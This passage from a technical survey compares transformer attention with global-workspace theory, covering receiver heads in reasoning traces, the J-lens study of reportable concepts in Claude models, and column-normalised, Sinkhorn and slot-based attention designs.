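Some positions do collect information that later ones use. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) examined prompts that teach a task by example, such as film reviews that each end in the label "positive" or "negative", followed by a review for the model to label. In the shallow layers of a GPT model, the label words gathered information from the examples before them. In the deep layers, the model used the label words to make its prediction. A label word's vector therefore depends on the prompt, unlike a start marker's. But in this account, its content goes mainly to the position that produces the answer instead of to many positions.

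In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues looked for contents with many readers. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Their data were 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, to 10 hard mathematics problems. For each head, they averaged the attention that each sentence received from sentences at least four places later, which is a column average with sentences in place of tokens.

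Most heads spread their attention over many sentences, but some, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few. The 16 most concentrated heads largely attended to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, against 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. They attended most to sentences that stated plans, expressed doubts or checked earlier steps, and little to sentences that carried out calculations.

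Three interventions tested whether such sentences matter:

- The model wrote 100 new continuations from the point just before a sentence, and Bogdan and colleagues compared the results when the replacement sentence had a different meaning. Sentences that drew more attention from receiver heads tended to have larger effects on what followed, with an average correlation of 0.22.
- They blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The results agreed with those from rewriting in 19 of the 20 solutions, though the average correlation was only 0.20.
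- Disabling receiver heads reduced the model's accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads.

These results link attention to influence only weakly. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary. A sentence's position in the solution affects its score, and blocking attention gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) later applied the attention score to a 7-billion-parameter relative of the model and also found that many influential sentences were planning or self-reflective. Because it used the same score, it extends the finding but doesn't test it independently.

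In one solution, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposed 20, then turned to checking that answer in sentence 12. It got 19 by another method, pointed out the conflict in sentence 43, and explained in sentence 66 that the leading zero does not count. Blocking attention to sentence 12 had especially large effects on sentences 43 and 66. Sentence 12 was available to every later position, but its strongest direct effects were on the few that dealt with the same conflict.

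## Evidence for a shared workspace inside language models

Attention weights show which positions read from which, but not what information those positions hold or which parts of the network use it. A workspace could form in the residual stream even though each attention head has a separate softmax competition for each reading position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the main evidence for one. It reports experiments that look inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model, for concepts the model could put into words. The paper bases its claim on how the network represents and uses these concepts, not on its attention patterns.

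### Finding what a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues searched for reportable concepts because verbal report is the usual sign of conscious access in people. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the residual stream for each token in the model's vocabulary. Strengthening the activation along that direction makes the model more likely to say the token, either at once or later. The method has three steps:

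1. For one layer and one position, calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream there would change the stream at the final layer, at that position and at every later one. The result is a matrix of sensitivities called a Jacobian.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 samples of text.
3. Multiply the average by the unembedding matrix, the fixed weights that turn the final vector into a score for every token.

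In symbols, for layer ℓ,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h))

Here h is the residual stream at one position, norm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector, and W is the unembedding matrix. The output is a ranked list of tokens. Averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output from its effect in one context. In a text that asks about legs, an activation for "spider" may raise the chance of "eight", but over many texts its more consistent effect is to make the model more likely to output "spider". The softmax in the formula is part of the measuring tool, and the layer itself does not make words compete in this way.

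Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, and there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so combinations of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually up to 25, with positive weights. Any activation then has a J-space component, which is the nearest such sum, and a remainder.

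With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the lens's output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the proposed workspace, it shows concepts related to the task. In the last few layers, it mainly shows the next token.

### Swapping and removing concepts

To test whether the concepts read by the J-lens affect what the model does, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly two J-lens vectors were present, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed a similar unspoken step, swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet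 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the hidden concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "spider" vector contained some of the answer "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly.

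Content is broadcast only if several consumers can use it. In prompts about France, the same swap of "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. A larger test covered 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words. Swapping made the correct new answer the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, while number swaps never did. Swaps failed most often where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or the lens may miss how the model represents them.

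The researchers also tested whether J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. They built a representation of each hidden concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways, and split it into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space content fixed, the answer changed in only 6 per cent of prompts, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through J-space.

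Some tasks do not depend on J-space even when it contains the relevant information. In one experiment the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question that followed:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
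| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes, correctly | Yes, correctly |

Results were similar for eight passages. The lens showed the language about equally often in every kind of task, including the two that the swap did not affect. Content can therefore be in J-space even when the model does not use it for the current task, which fits VanRullen and Kanai's view that broadcast makes content available without requiring every module to act on it.

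Other information enters J-space only when a task calls for it. To continue a text with lines of even width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the count, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

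Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Removing them over the widest band reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to near zero. Scores for classifying sentiment, judging grammar and finding answers in a given text hardly changed. Performance on translation, summarising and completing analogies fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

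These experiments are the strongest evidence that J-space has a special function, because they involve changing its contents and observing the effect. They show that many operations can use the same concept, but they don't show whether concepts have to compete for a place in J-space.

### How much J-space can hold

J-space is small compared with everything else the model represents. At each layer tested, its vectors explained at most 10 per cent more of the variance in the residual stream than the same number of random directions. But a small share of variance does not by itself imply competition, because a channel with little capacity can still have some unused.

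To estimate how many vectors are active at once, the researchers reconstructed an activation from an increasing number of vectors until adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. They typically found about 25 in the middle layers. Dehaene and Naccache point out in their commentary that this is far above most estimates of human working memory, which are three or four items. They suspect that the method inflates the count, since several tokens can describe one object or scene.

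Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and, at each comma, counted the list words that ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens in at least one layer of the middle band. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared, however long the list became, and only one or two appeared in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The lens was showing the shared topic through the many words that belong to it. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that J-space holds a small number of coherent ideas, and perhaps a single overall context.

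New topics displaced old ones. After a list of eight animals, a single colour word filled the readout with colours and removed most of the animals. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed in the readout throughout its own block and disappeared within a few words of the next one. A category's disappearance depended more on the arrival of a new category than on how many words had passed, as expected if categories compete for limited room.

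However, a word can leave the top 25 because other words have become stronger, even if its own activation has not changed. The results held when the researchers changed the cutoff, so the choice of 25 probably did not produce them, but any cutoff in a ranking still measures relative strength.

The direction of displacement also differs from that in the attentional blink. In Dehaene's simulations of the blink, the first target occupies the workspace and keeps the second out, whereas in the lists the newest category took over almost at once.

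### Ambiguous words and simultaneous tasks

Ignition should make a system commit to one interpretation of an ambiguous input. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and placed the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer they measured where the activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed names, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other.

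In the early layers, the position on this line followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed near one end or the other and switched sharply between them at a threshold. For the most ambiguous blends, early activations clustered around 0.5. By halfway through the network, the J-space component had split into two clusters, near 0 and near 1, while much of the remainder was still around 0.5. The remainder split too in later layers.

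This looks like ignition, with some differences. The sharpening also appears in the full activation, which is measured without the lens, so it is not an artefact of the lens. But the two clusters came from different sentences and pairs of countries. In people, the same stimulus at threshold can lead to either outcome on different trials, whereas a transformer's forward pass is deterministic, so the same blend in the same sentence would give the same outcome each time. Representations outside J-space also sharpened, though somewhat later, so the effect may partly reflect how the middle layers treat any input.

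Competition should also appear when a model has to process two things at once. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence while concentrating on two other things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, both could appear in the lens at the same token. If one was in the top ten, the chance that the other was too was 0.46, close to the 0.53 expected if the two had no effect on each other. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the two rarely shared a token, with a chance of 0.09 against an expected 0.29.

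In one example, the fruit appeared at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly", and the answer, seven, appeared at the later word "on". The answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied text in 95 per cent of trials when the model only had to do the sum, and in 72 per cent when it also had to think about fruit. Two simple concepts could thus coexist, while a calculation tended to exclude other content from the positions it used. This resembles the difficulty people have doing two demanding tasks at once more than it resembles a strict limit of one item.

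### How widely J-space connects to the rest of the model

The swaps show that several operations can use a J-space content, and the model's weights show how many parts of the network could in principle read it. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the feed-forward network of the next layer and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, the response to J-lens vectors was up to about ten times the response to random directions. The directions in which individual neurons write their output did not produce a similar increase.

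They also compared the weights of single neurons with features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler directions. They divided a sample of features into six equal groups by how closely each feature aligned with J-space. If alignment made no difference, each group would contain the best match for about 17 per cent of neurons. At the peak, the most aligned group contained the best input match for 42 per cent of neurons, and the least aligned group contained it for 6 per cent.

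Neurons' input connections read from J-space most strongly early in the middle band, and their output connections wrote to it most strongly near the end. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many processes read the workspace as soon as it forms, while late writing prepares the output. This order also limits broadcast in a network that runs only forward, because early layers cannot read what later layers write at the same position.

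Only attention can carry J-space content between positions. J-lens vectors matched the value and output weights of attention heads much more strongly than their query and key weights, so J-space directions seem to matter more for what a head carries than for which positions it attends to. A variant of the lens that keeps attention weights fixed when calculating the Jacobians also supports this. It found hidden concepts about as well as the standard lens, and removing its directions sometimes had a larger effect on the output.

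A small set of heads appears to specialise in this transfer. The researchers switched off the 1 per cent of heads in the middle band that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately. At the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 tokens in the lens stayed there, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. Switching off the selected heads therefore changed J-space much more than it changed next-token predictions.

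### Who competes, and for which consumers

In J-space, concepts compete for strong activation in the residual stream at one position. The attention heads and feed-forward networks in later layers can all use a concept that is strongly active there. At a single position, J-space is therefore closer to a shared contest than a row of attention weights is, because many components can use the result, while only one head uses a given row of attention weights.

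The residual stream is a sum, so two concepts can both be strong in it, and the architecture does not require them to compete. The limits that Gurnee and colleagues found must therefore come from what the model has learned, but they have not identified the mechanism that lets a concept into the workspace. Softmax attention probably contributes by selecting what each position receives, though the feed-forward networks could also strengthen some concepts and weaken others.

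Each position has its own J-space contents. While the model copied the sentence about the crooked painting, its J-space held fruit at one token and a number at another. "Global" therefore means that many circuits can use the same contents, not that every position holds them. The lens's average includes effects on later positions, but a concept that is ready to influence later words need not be active at each of them.

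The swap experiments give weaker evidence of sharing between positions than of sharing between circuits. In the "spider" and "France" tests, the researchers made the same change at every position, so the results cannot show whether a concept placed at one position would have reached the others.

An experiment on reporting an injected thought gives better evidence. The prompt told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations, and the researchers added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the activations for the user's message. At the best injection strength, the model reported the injected concept in its answer in most trials, and it did not say "lightning" elsewhere in the answer. Switching off the specialised heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

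Content can therefore travel from earlier positions to a later one and affect the model's output there. But the specialised heads still use softmax attention, with a separate row of attention weights for each reading position. The measurements that identified these heads used the model's fixed weights, so they cannot show where the heads attend in a given text or whether different reading positions receive the same content.

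The analogy is easier to defend if successive positions are treated as moments in time. A person's workspace also holds different things at different moments, and a language model produces its text one token at a time. On this reading, each position has a brief workspace that serves all the later layers, and attention links it to earlier positions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the layers and the sequence as two time dimensions, and add that a transformer can retrieve any earlier representation computed at a lower layer. Content that loses its place in J-space at one position may therefore still be available from another, so the loss would matter less than in a human brain, where working memory fades within seconds.

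The paper acknowledges the lack of separate specialists and of loops. It also reports some competition for J-space, but leaves open whether this matches ignition in the brain.

The lens also has just one vector per token, so a concept such as "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". It might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" together without showing how they relate. The apparent absence of a workspace in the first third of the network may reflect a failure of the lens at those depths. The count of concepts could be too high or too low, because the lens can split one idea into several tokens and miss another entirely.

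### What Dehaene and Naccache think is missing

Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark in consciousness research. They consider J-space an analogue of the global neuronal workspace and think it meets their criterion of global availability, because the same contents support both report and flexible reasoning. They find it most interesting that training produced this organisation without anyone building it in, because it suggests that brains and machines may both develop a workspace to solve the same problem.

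They wrote at first that the study had not established ignition, the competitive, all-or-none entry into the workspace. They proposed presenting stimuli at graded strengths, including exactly at the threshold, and asking the model to hold two concepts at once. After seeing the added analyses of ambiguous input and simultaneous tasks, they concluded that J-space has a limited capacity but that its limits may differ from those of the human workspace. They also stress that recurrent loops keep the brain's workspace active without outside input, whereas a transformer mainly reacts to the text it receives. The transformer's depth and its production of successive tokens could partly make up for this.

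The most direct test of ignition they propose is to show a model that can process images the same picture at different levels of contrast. If ignition occurs, activity in early layers should rise gradually, while the J-space representation should switch on at a threshold. Pictures at the threshold should produce two clusters of responses. The experiment with blended country names tested a related prediction, but its stimuli were ambiguous rather than faint. The model had to choose between two countries, whereas it could fail to register a faint picture at all.

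Another proposed test is based on trace conditioning, a form of learning in which a gap separates a signal from the event it predicts. People and other animals can learn such a link without conscious access if the two overlap in time, but not if a second or two passes between them. Jack Lindsey, one of the study's authors, suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, for example "violin" and "river", with unrelated words between them. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results show that removing J-space content impairs the model when there is a gap but not when the two words are adjacent. The test is relevant to sharing between positions because the model has to use the first word much later in the sequence. Full results would show whether J-space helps with this or whether an attention head can simply look the word up.

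Gurnee and colleagues used an inclusion and exclusion test, which checks whether a system can suppress an automatic response. They gave the model sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name either the country or a different one. Across 63 items, removing the vector for the implied concept from early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made it fail to avoid the concept about five times as often. In the 1998 simulation of the Stroop task, the workspace similarly suppressed a strong habit so that a weaker response could win.

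Two further tests would look at prediction and self-monitoring. In the local-global test, people hear a sequence such as AAAAB several times. They can predict each sound from the previous one without being conscious, but need conscious access to learn the whole pattern. For self-monitoring, Dehaene and Naccache suggest looking for signs of confidence and detected errors in J-space. In the nearest result so far, the word "damn" appeared in J-space in 82 per cent of trials in which the model had been told not to think of something, against 30 per cent in the same model before its training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction itself might produce the word, even if the model had followed it.

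Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey while the Anthropic team was still revising the study, and some of their suggestions led to new experiments. Dehaene also used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of their commentary. The exchange improved the tests, but it also makes independent replication more important.

Anthropic published their text with two other invited commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Butlin and Long wrote one with Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett. Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the other and replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights anyone can download. This check is valuable because researchers outside Anthropic cannot examine Claude's weights. Anthropic has also released code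 for computing the lens on other models.

### Selection that depends on the question

Testing ignition with images requires a lens that can read visual representations. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Jiahao Huang and Jun Wang built two lenses for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These models process an image in a vision encoder, which divides it into patches, and then pass the result to a language decoder together with the question. One lens reads the encoder and the other reads the decoder. Both produce lists from the same vocabulary, so the concepts available at each stage can be compared.

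Huang and Wang had to change the averaging in the original method. An image usually supplies many more tokens than a question, so a plain average would mostly reflect the image. They therefore average image, text and formatting tokens separately and give the three groups equal weight in the decoder lens. They count only effects on text positions. For visual states, they also subtract the average state over a set of ordinary photographs, because otherwise the same uninformative words rank near the top for every picture.

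The encoder lens can read a concept such as "bicycle" from a single patch or from the average of all patches, before the encoder's output is combined with the question. In the decoder, the concepts that rank highly depend on the question. Asking what a coloured object is and asking what colour it is can make different concepts accessible for the same picture. This agrees with the finding that Sonnet 4.5 brings the length of a line into J-space only when a question requires it.

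Huang and Wang also changed the concepts they had found, which redirected the models' answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning. The effects generally grew when they used several related tokens for each concept instead of one. Concepts in J-space thus influence later processing in these models too. The results were similar across model families and sizes, despite differences in internal organisation, so the findings are less likely to be peculiar to Claude. However, the method is an adapted version of the same lens and may share its blind spots.

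In a separate experiment, Huang and Wang trained a vision-language model and examined it at successive stages of training. Concepts from the image became readable early, but the model only later learned to select reliably among them according to the question. Representing a concept in a widely usable form is therefore a different ability from choosing the right one. The decoder had attention throughout training, so having an attention mechanism was not enough to produce this selection.

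## Normalising over readers, or over both sides

Softmax attention runs a separate competition for each reader. The obvious way to connect these competitions is to normalise down the columns of the attention matrix instead of along its rows, so that each sum covers all the readers. Researchers have built attention layers that do this, and others that normalise both rows and columns. Both designs connect the readers, but they do so by making them compete for the same content.

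### Softmax over readers

To normalise over readers, divide each exponentiated score by the total of its column instead of its row:

R_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_kj)

The sum runs over the readers k, while the content j stays fixed. The three-reader example then gives these shares:

| Reader | Scores for A, B, C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
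| 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 1.07 |

These numbers are close to the softmax weights but measure a different share. Under softmax attention, A made up 91 per cent of what reader 1 received. Here reader 1 receives 91 per cent of A's weight, and the other two readers share the remaining 9 per cent. The readers in each column now compete for the content, whereas in a global workspace the contents compete and every consumer receives the winner. Because each content has one unit of weight to divide among the readers, this step cannot send it in full to all three.

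Two changes to the scores show how far normalising over readers is from broadcast. If reader 1's score for B rises from 0 to 3, reader 2's share of B falls from 0.84 to 0.47, although reader 2's scores are unchanged. In a shared contest decided by average scores, the same rise would have helped B reach everyone. Adding 6 to every reader's score for B made B win all three rows under ordinary softmax, but it has no effect here because the factor e⁶ cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Normalising over readers therefore removes the shared part of the score, which is the part that can bring readers to the same content.

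Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) used this normalisation in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* to separate the objects in a picture. Their module groups the feature vectors that another network has computed from an image into a few vectors called slots. The slots start at random values and act as the readers. At each step, softmax over the slots divides every feature among them, so the better one slot matches a feature, the less of it the others receive. *When Slots Compete* (2026) compares the procedure to soft k-means clustering, with the slots as cluster centres.

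The shares in a slot's row need not add up to 1, so the module then divides each row by its total. In the example, reader 2's row becomes 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Each slot receives the resulting weighted average of the values, which a small recurrent network uses to update the slot. Locatello and colleagues trained the module with three rounds of this process.

Dividing by the row totals lets several readers receive the same content at full weight, but never all of them. Suppose that each of the three readers takes a third of A, and that reader 3 also takes all of B and C. After the division, readers 1 and 2 give A a weight of 1 because they take nothing else, while reader 3 gives it 1/7. A cannot have the strictly largest share in every row, because its column total would then exceed B's, and both totals are one. Dividing by the row totals does not change the order within a row, so no content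 can have the strictly largest weight for every reader.

This suits slot attention, which has a different purpose from a workspace. A workspace has to leave out most of the input, whereas Locatello and colleagues chose their normalisation partly because it keeps attention from ignoring any of it. That makes sense when every part of a picture belongs to some object or to the background. On images of overlapping shapes, their method scored 91.3 out of 100 for agreement with the true grouping, against 76.7 for an earlier system called IODINE.

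### Normalising over readers, then over contents

Ding and colleagues use the same two steps inside ordinary transformer layers. They call standard attention "upper-normalized", because it normalises for each reader in the upper layer, and theirs "doubly-normalized", because it normalises first for each content in the lower layer and then for each reader. They aimed to keep the contents that standard attention explains away.

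Ding and colleagues trace the problem to the Gaussian mixture, a statistical model in which data points scatter around several centres. Standard attention corresponds to a mixture in which the contents are the centres and the readers' outputs are the data. A centre need not generate any data, so a content may contribute nothing. Ding and colleagues swap the roles, making the contents the data and the readers the centres, so the model has to account for every content.

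In doubly normalised attention over S contents, each content's column sum, which is the total weight it receives, is at least 1/S. Normalising over readers first makes each column sum to one. Each row then has S entries of at most one, so its total is at most S, and dividing by the row totals leaves every column sum at 1/S or more. In one model for answering questions about images, S was 100, so every content received a total weight of at least 0.01.

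They also tested a hybrid, in which each head learns a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of standard and doubly normalised weights:

| Task | Standard | Doubly normalised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (accuracy, %) | 69.50 | 70.01 | not reported |
| Questions about a text, some unanswerable (exact matches, %) | 80.2 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| Exam reading comprehension (accuracy, %) | 74.2 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
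| Writing headlines (word overlap with the real headline) | 38.02 | 38.19 | 38.27 |

The gains are small, and the one in reading comprehension is within the margin of error. For the two text-understanding tasks, Ding and colleagues pretrained one model per scheme and repeated only the fine-tuning, so chance differences between the pretrained models could explain part of the gains.

The learned mixtures are more informative than the scores. In the image-question model, the mixture moved entirely to doubly normalised attention. In the pretrained language model, it favoured doubly normalised attention in all 24 layers, though less strongly near the output. For headlines, it leaned towards standard attention, which can exclude contents completely. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the need to filter out unimportant information. Doubly normalised attention alone still beat standard attention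 on headlines, so complete exclusion was not necessary.

### Alternating until rows and columns both sum to one

Doubly normalised attention ends with the rows, after which the columns no longer sum to one. Repeating the two normalisations brings both closer to one, a procedure known as Sinkhorn's algorithm. Sander and colleagues use it in place of softmax in a transformer that they call the Sinkformer:

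1. Exponentiate all the scores.
2. Divide each row by its total, which gives the ordinary softmax weights.
3. Divide each column by its total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, finishing with the rows.

The limit is a doubly stochastic matrix, in which every row and every column sums to one. Counting each division of the rows or columns as one iteration, Sander and colleagues found that three to five were usually enough. In the three-reader example, five iterations bring the column sums to 1.00, 1.03 and 0.97. The limit is:

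| Reader | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

Such a matrix cannot give all readers a common winner. Suppose that it has N readers and N contents, and that every row is the same list of weights w:

- Column j contains w_j once for each reader, so it sums to N·w_j.
- Every column sums to one, so w_j = 1/N for every content j.

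The readers can therefore agree completely only if each receives an even average of all the contents, so no content is selected over the others. Two readers also cannot each give more than half of their weight to the same content, because its column sum would then exceed one.

Sander and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to all the scores in a row or a column leaves the result of Sinkhorn's algorithm unchanged. If every reader's score for B rises by 6, the limit is still the matrix above. After only three iterations, B no longer gets the most weight from every reader. Reader 1 gives 0.69 to A, reader 2 gives 0.98 to B and reader 3 gives 0.71 to C. Yin and colleagues split a score into three terms, and only the reader-specific one affects the limit.

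Stacking layers does not remove the restriction, because the product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic. If attention alone passed information from layer to layer, no content could dominate what every reader receives, however deep the network.

Sander and colleagues wanted attention to follow a "democratic principle", in which every content takes part in some interaction, and were not trying to build a workspace.

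### What the normalisation does in trained models

Sinkhorn normalisation keeps readers apart in trained models as well as in theory. The evidence comes from work on rank collapse, in which repeated attention makes the vectors at all positions more and more alike. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard, 2026) compares how fast this happens with softmax and with Sinkhorn's algorithm. For networks made of attention alone, and assuming small scores, it proves that the distance of the vectors from their common average after a layer is at most a constant times the cube of the distance before it. With a constant of 1, a distance of 0.1 would fall to at most 0.001 after one layer and one billionth after two. Sinkhorn normalisation therefore does not prevent collapse in these networks, and earlier work had shown an equally rapid collapse for softmax.

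Lapenna and colleagues also trained full transformers, with feed-forward networks and a residual stream, on three classification tasks. They picked one head from each of several layers, multiplied the heads' attention matrices, and measured how far the product was from rank one, where all its rows are identical. They drew 100 combinations of heads for each number of layers. Over products of up to eight matrices, Sinkhorn normalisation kept the rows more distinct than softmax did in 98.6 per cent of cases for news articles, 78.8 per cent for photographs of cats and dogs, and 65.5 per cent for handwritten digits.

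The advantage disappeared in products of randomly generated matrices, so it depends on how the layers of a trained network work together. It was also clearer in the matrices than in the layers' output vectors, which differed markedly only in the news model. Each row of a product shows how much one position has received from every original position. In these models, Sinkhorn normalisation usually left positions with more varied mixtures of the input, whereas broadcast would have given them all the same content.

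More varied mixtures can help with other tasks. In Sander and colleagues' tests on three-dimensional shapes, replacing softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm raised average accuracy from 85.8 to 88.3 per cent in one architecture, but only from 92.5 to 92.7 per cent in another. In translation, they replaced softmax only in the encoder, because the decoder has a causal mask, and the scores were almost the same as with softmax.

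*RADAR* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Sinkhorn normalisation to planning delivery routes where one-way streets can make the journey from one stop to another longer than the journey back. With softmax, the weight that stop i gives to stop j takes account of i's other options but not of the other stops that j might suit. Also normalising the columns takes account of those stops, so competition between readers helps set the weights. Yi and colleagues report substantial gains from the change.

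Shahbazi, Thrash and colleagues (2025) found in *LOTFormer* that the rivalry can also make image classifiers less accurate. In a small transformer trained on the ImageNet photographs, a Sinkformer classified 70.2 per cent of images correctly, against 72.2 per cent for softmax. They point to the classification token, an extra position that gathers information from the whole image and determines the answer. In the extreme case, a doubly stochastic matrix pairs each reader with exactly one content, so the classification token would read only a single patch of the image. Their own doubly stochastic method reached 68.2 per cent when the constraint applied to every row, and 73.2 per cent when the classification token kept an ordinary softmax.

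Their method, LOTFormer, also has a bottleneck, as a workspace does. It connects readers to contents through a small number of learned points called pivots, 32 in the best version of this classifier, instead of comparing each reader with each content directly. Each pivot links a cluster of contents to a cluster of readers. With only one pivot, all the readers would agree, but by the proof above they could agree only on the even average.

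That result depends on requiring every column to sum to one. Shahbazi and colleagues treat attention as a transport problem, in which a fixed amount of weight leaves each content and a fixed amount reaches each reader, and these amounts can be unequal. If B's column had to sum to N and every other column to zero, all N readers would give B their full weight. But the column totals would then determine the winner before any reader was matched with a content, so a separate competition would have to set those totals.

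## Architectures that hold one contest for all readers

In ordinary attention, each reader has its own query, so there is a separate contest for each one. A network can instead keep the softmax over contents but take its queries from a small shared memory. The contents then compete for places in that memory, and all the readers draw on what it holds. VanRullen and Kanai's proposal has this form, with a single query that comes from the current task. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built such a layer and trained it on a range of tasks.

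In Goyal and colleagues' transformers, each position counts as a specialist, while in their recurrent networks each specialist is a small network with its own state. They use driving to illustrate why specialists might need a shared channel. One specialist tracks the car's position in its lane and another adjusts the steering, while others detect loud sounds or a child on the street. An alert from any specialist has to override the usual routine, which is harder to arrange if specialists exchange messages only in pairs.

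### Writing to the workspace and reading from it

The workspace consists of a few slots, each of them a vector. At every stage of processing, which means a time step in a recurrent network or a layer in a transformer, the network goes through four steps:

1. Each specialist computes its own state from the input.
2. Each slot issues a query based on what it already holds, and each specialist offers a key and a value. Softmax over the specialists turns the match scores into weights, and the slot takes in the weighted sum of the values.
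3. Each specialist issues a query, and each slot offers a key and a value. Softmax over the slots gives the weights, and the specialist adds the weighted sum to its state.
4. Each specialist updates its state on its own, with a feed-forward network in a transformer or one step of a recurrent network.

The specialists compete in the second step. Slot attention also takes its queries from slots, but its softmax runs over the slots, so the slots compete for each piece of content.

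Goyal and colleagues also tried a hard version of the competition, in which only the k specialists with the highest scores can write. If a slot's scores for A, B and C are 1, 1.33 and 1, the soft version fills the slot with 0.29 of A, 0.41 of B and 0.29 of C, while the hard version with k = 1 fills it with B alone. Like ignition, the hard version excludes the losers completely. But it has no threshold, because k specialists write even when all the scores are low.

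Passing information through the slots also saves computation. With 4,096 positions and 8 slots, the two steps together compute 65,536 scores per head, while ordinary attention computes nearly 17 million.

### The combined attention matrix

The write and read steps together determine how much of each content reaches each reader. Let W be the table of write weights, with one row for each slot and one column for each content. Let S be the table of read weights, with one row for each reader and one column for each slot. Content j can reach reader i through any of the slots, so its total weight is

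a_ij = Σ_k s_ik w_kj

where k runs over the slots. For the whole table, this is the matrix product

A = SW

Each row of S and of W sums to one, so each row of A does too. Each row of A is a weighted average of the rows of W, so the rank of A cannot exceed the number of slots.

With one slot, each reader's softmax has only one score to work on. Whatever that score is, the weight is 1, because softmax divides the exponentiated score by itself. S is then a column of ones, W is a single row wᵀ, and

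A = 1wᵀ

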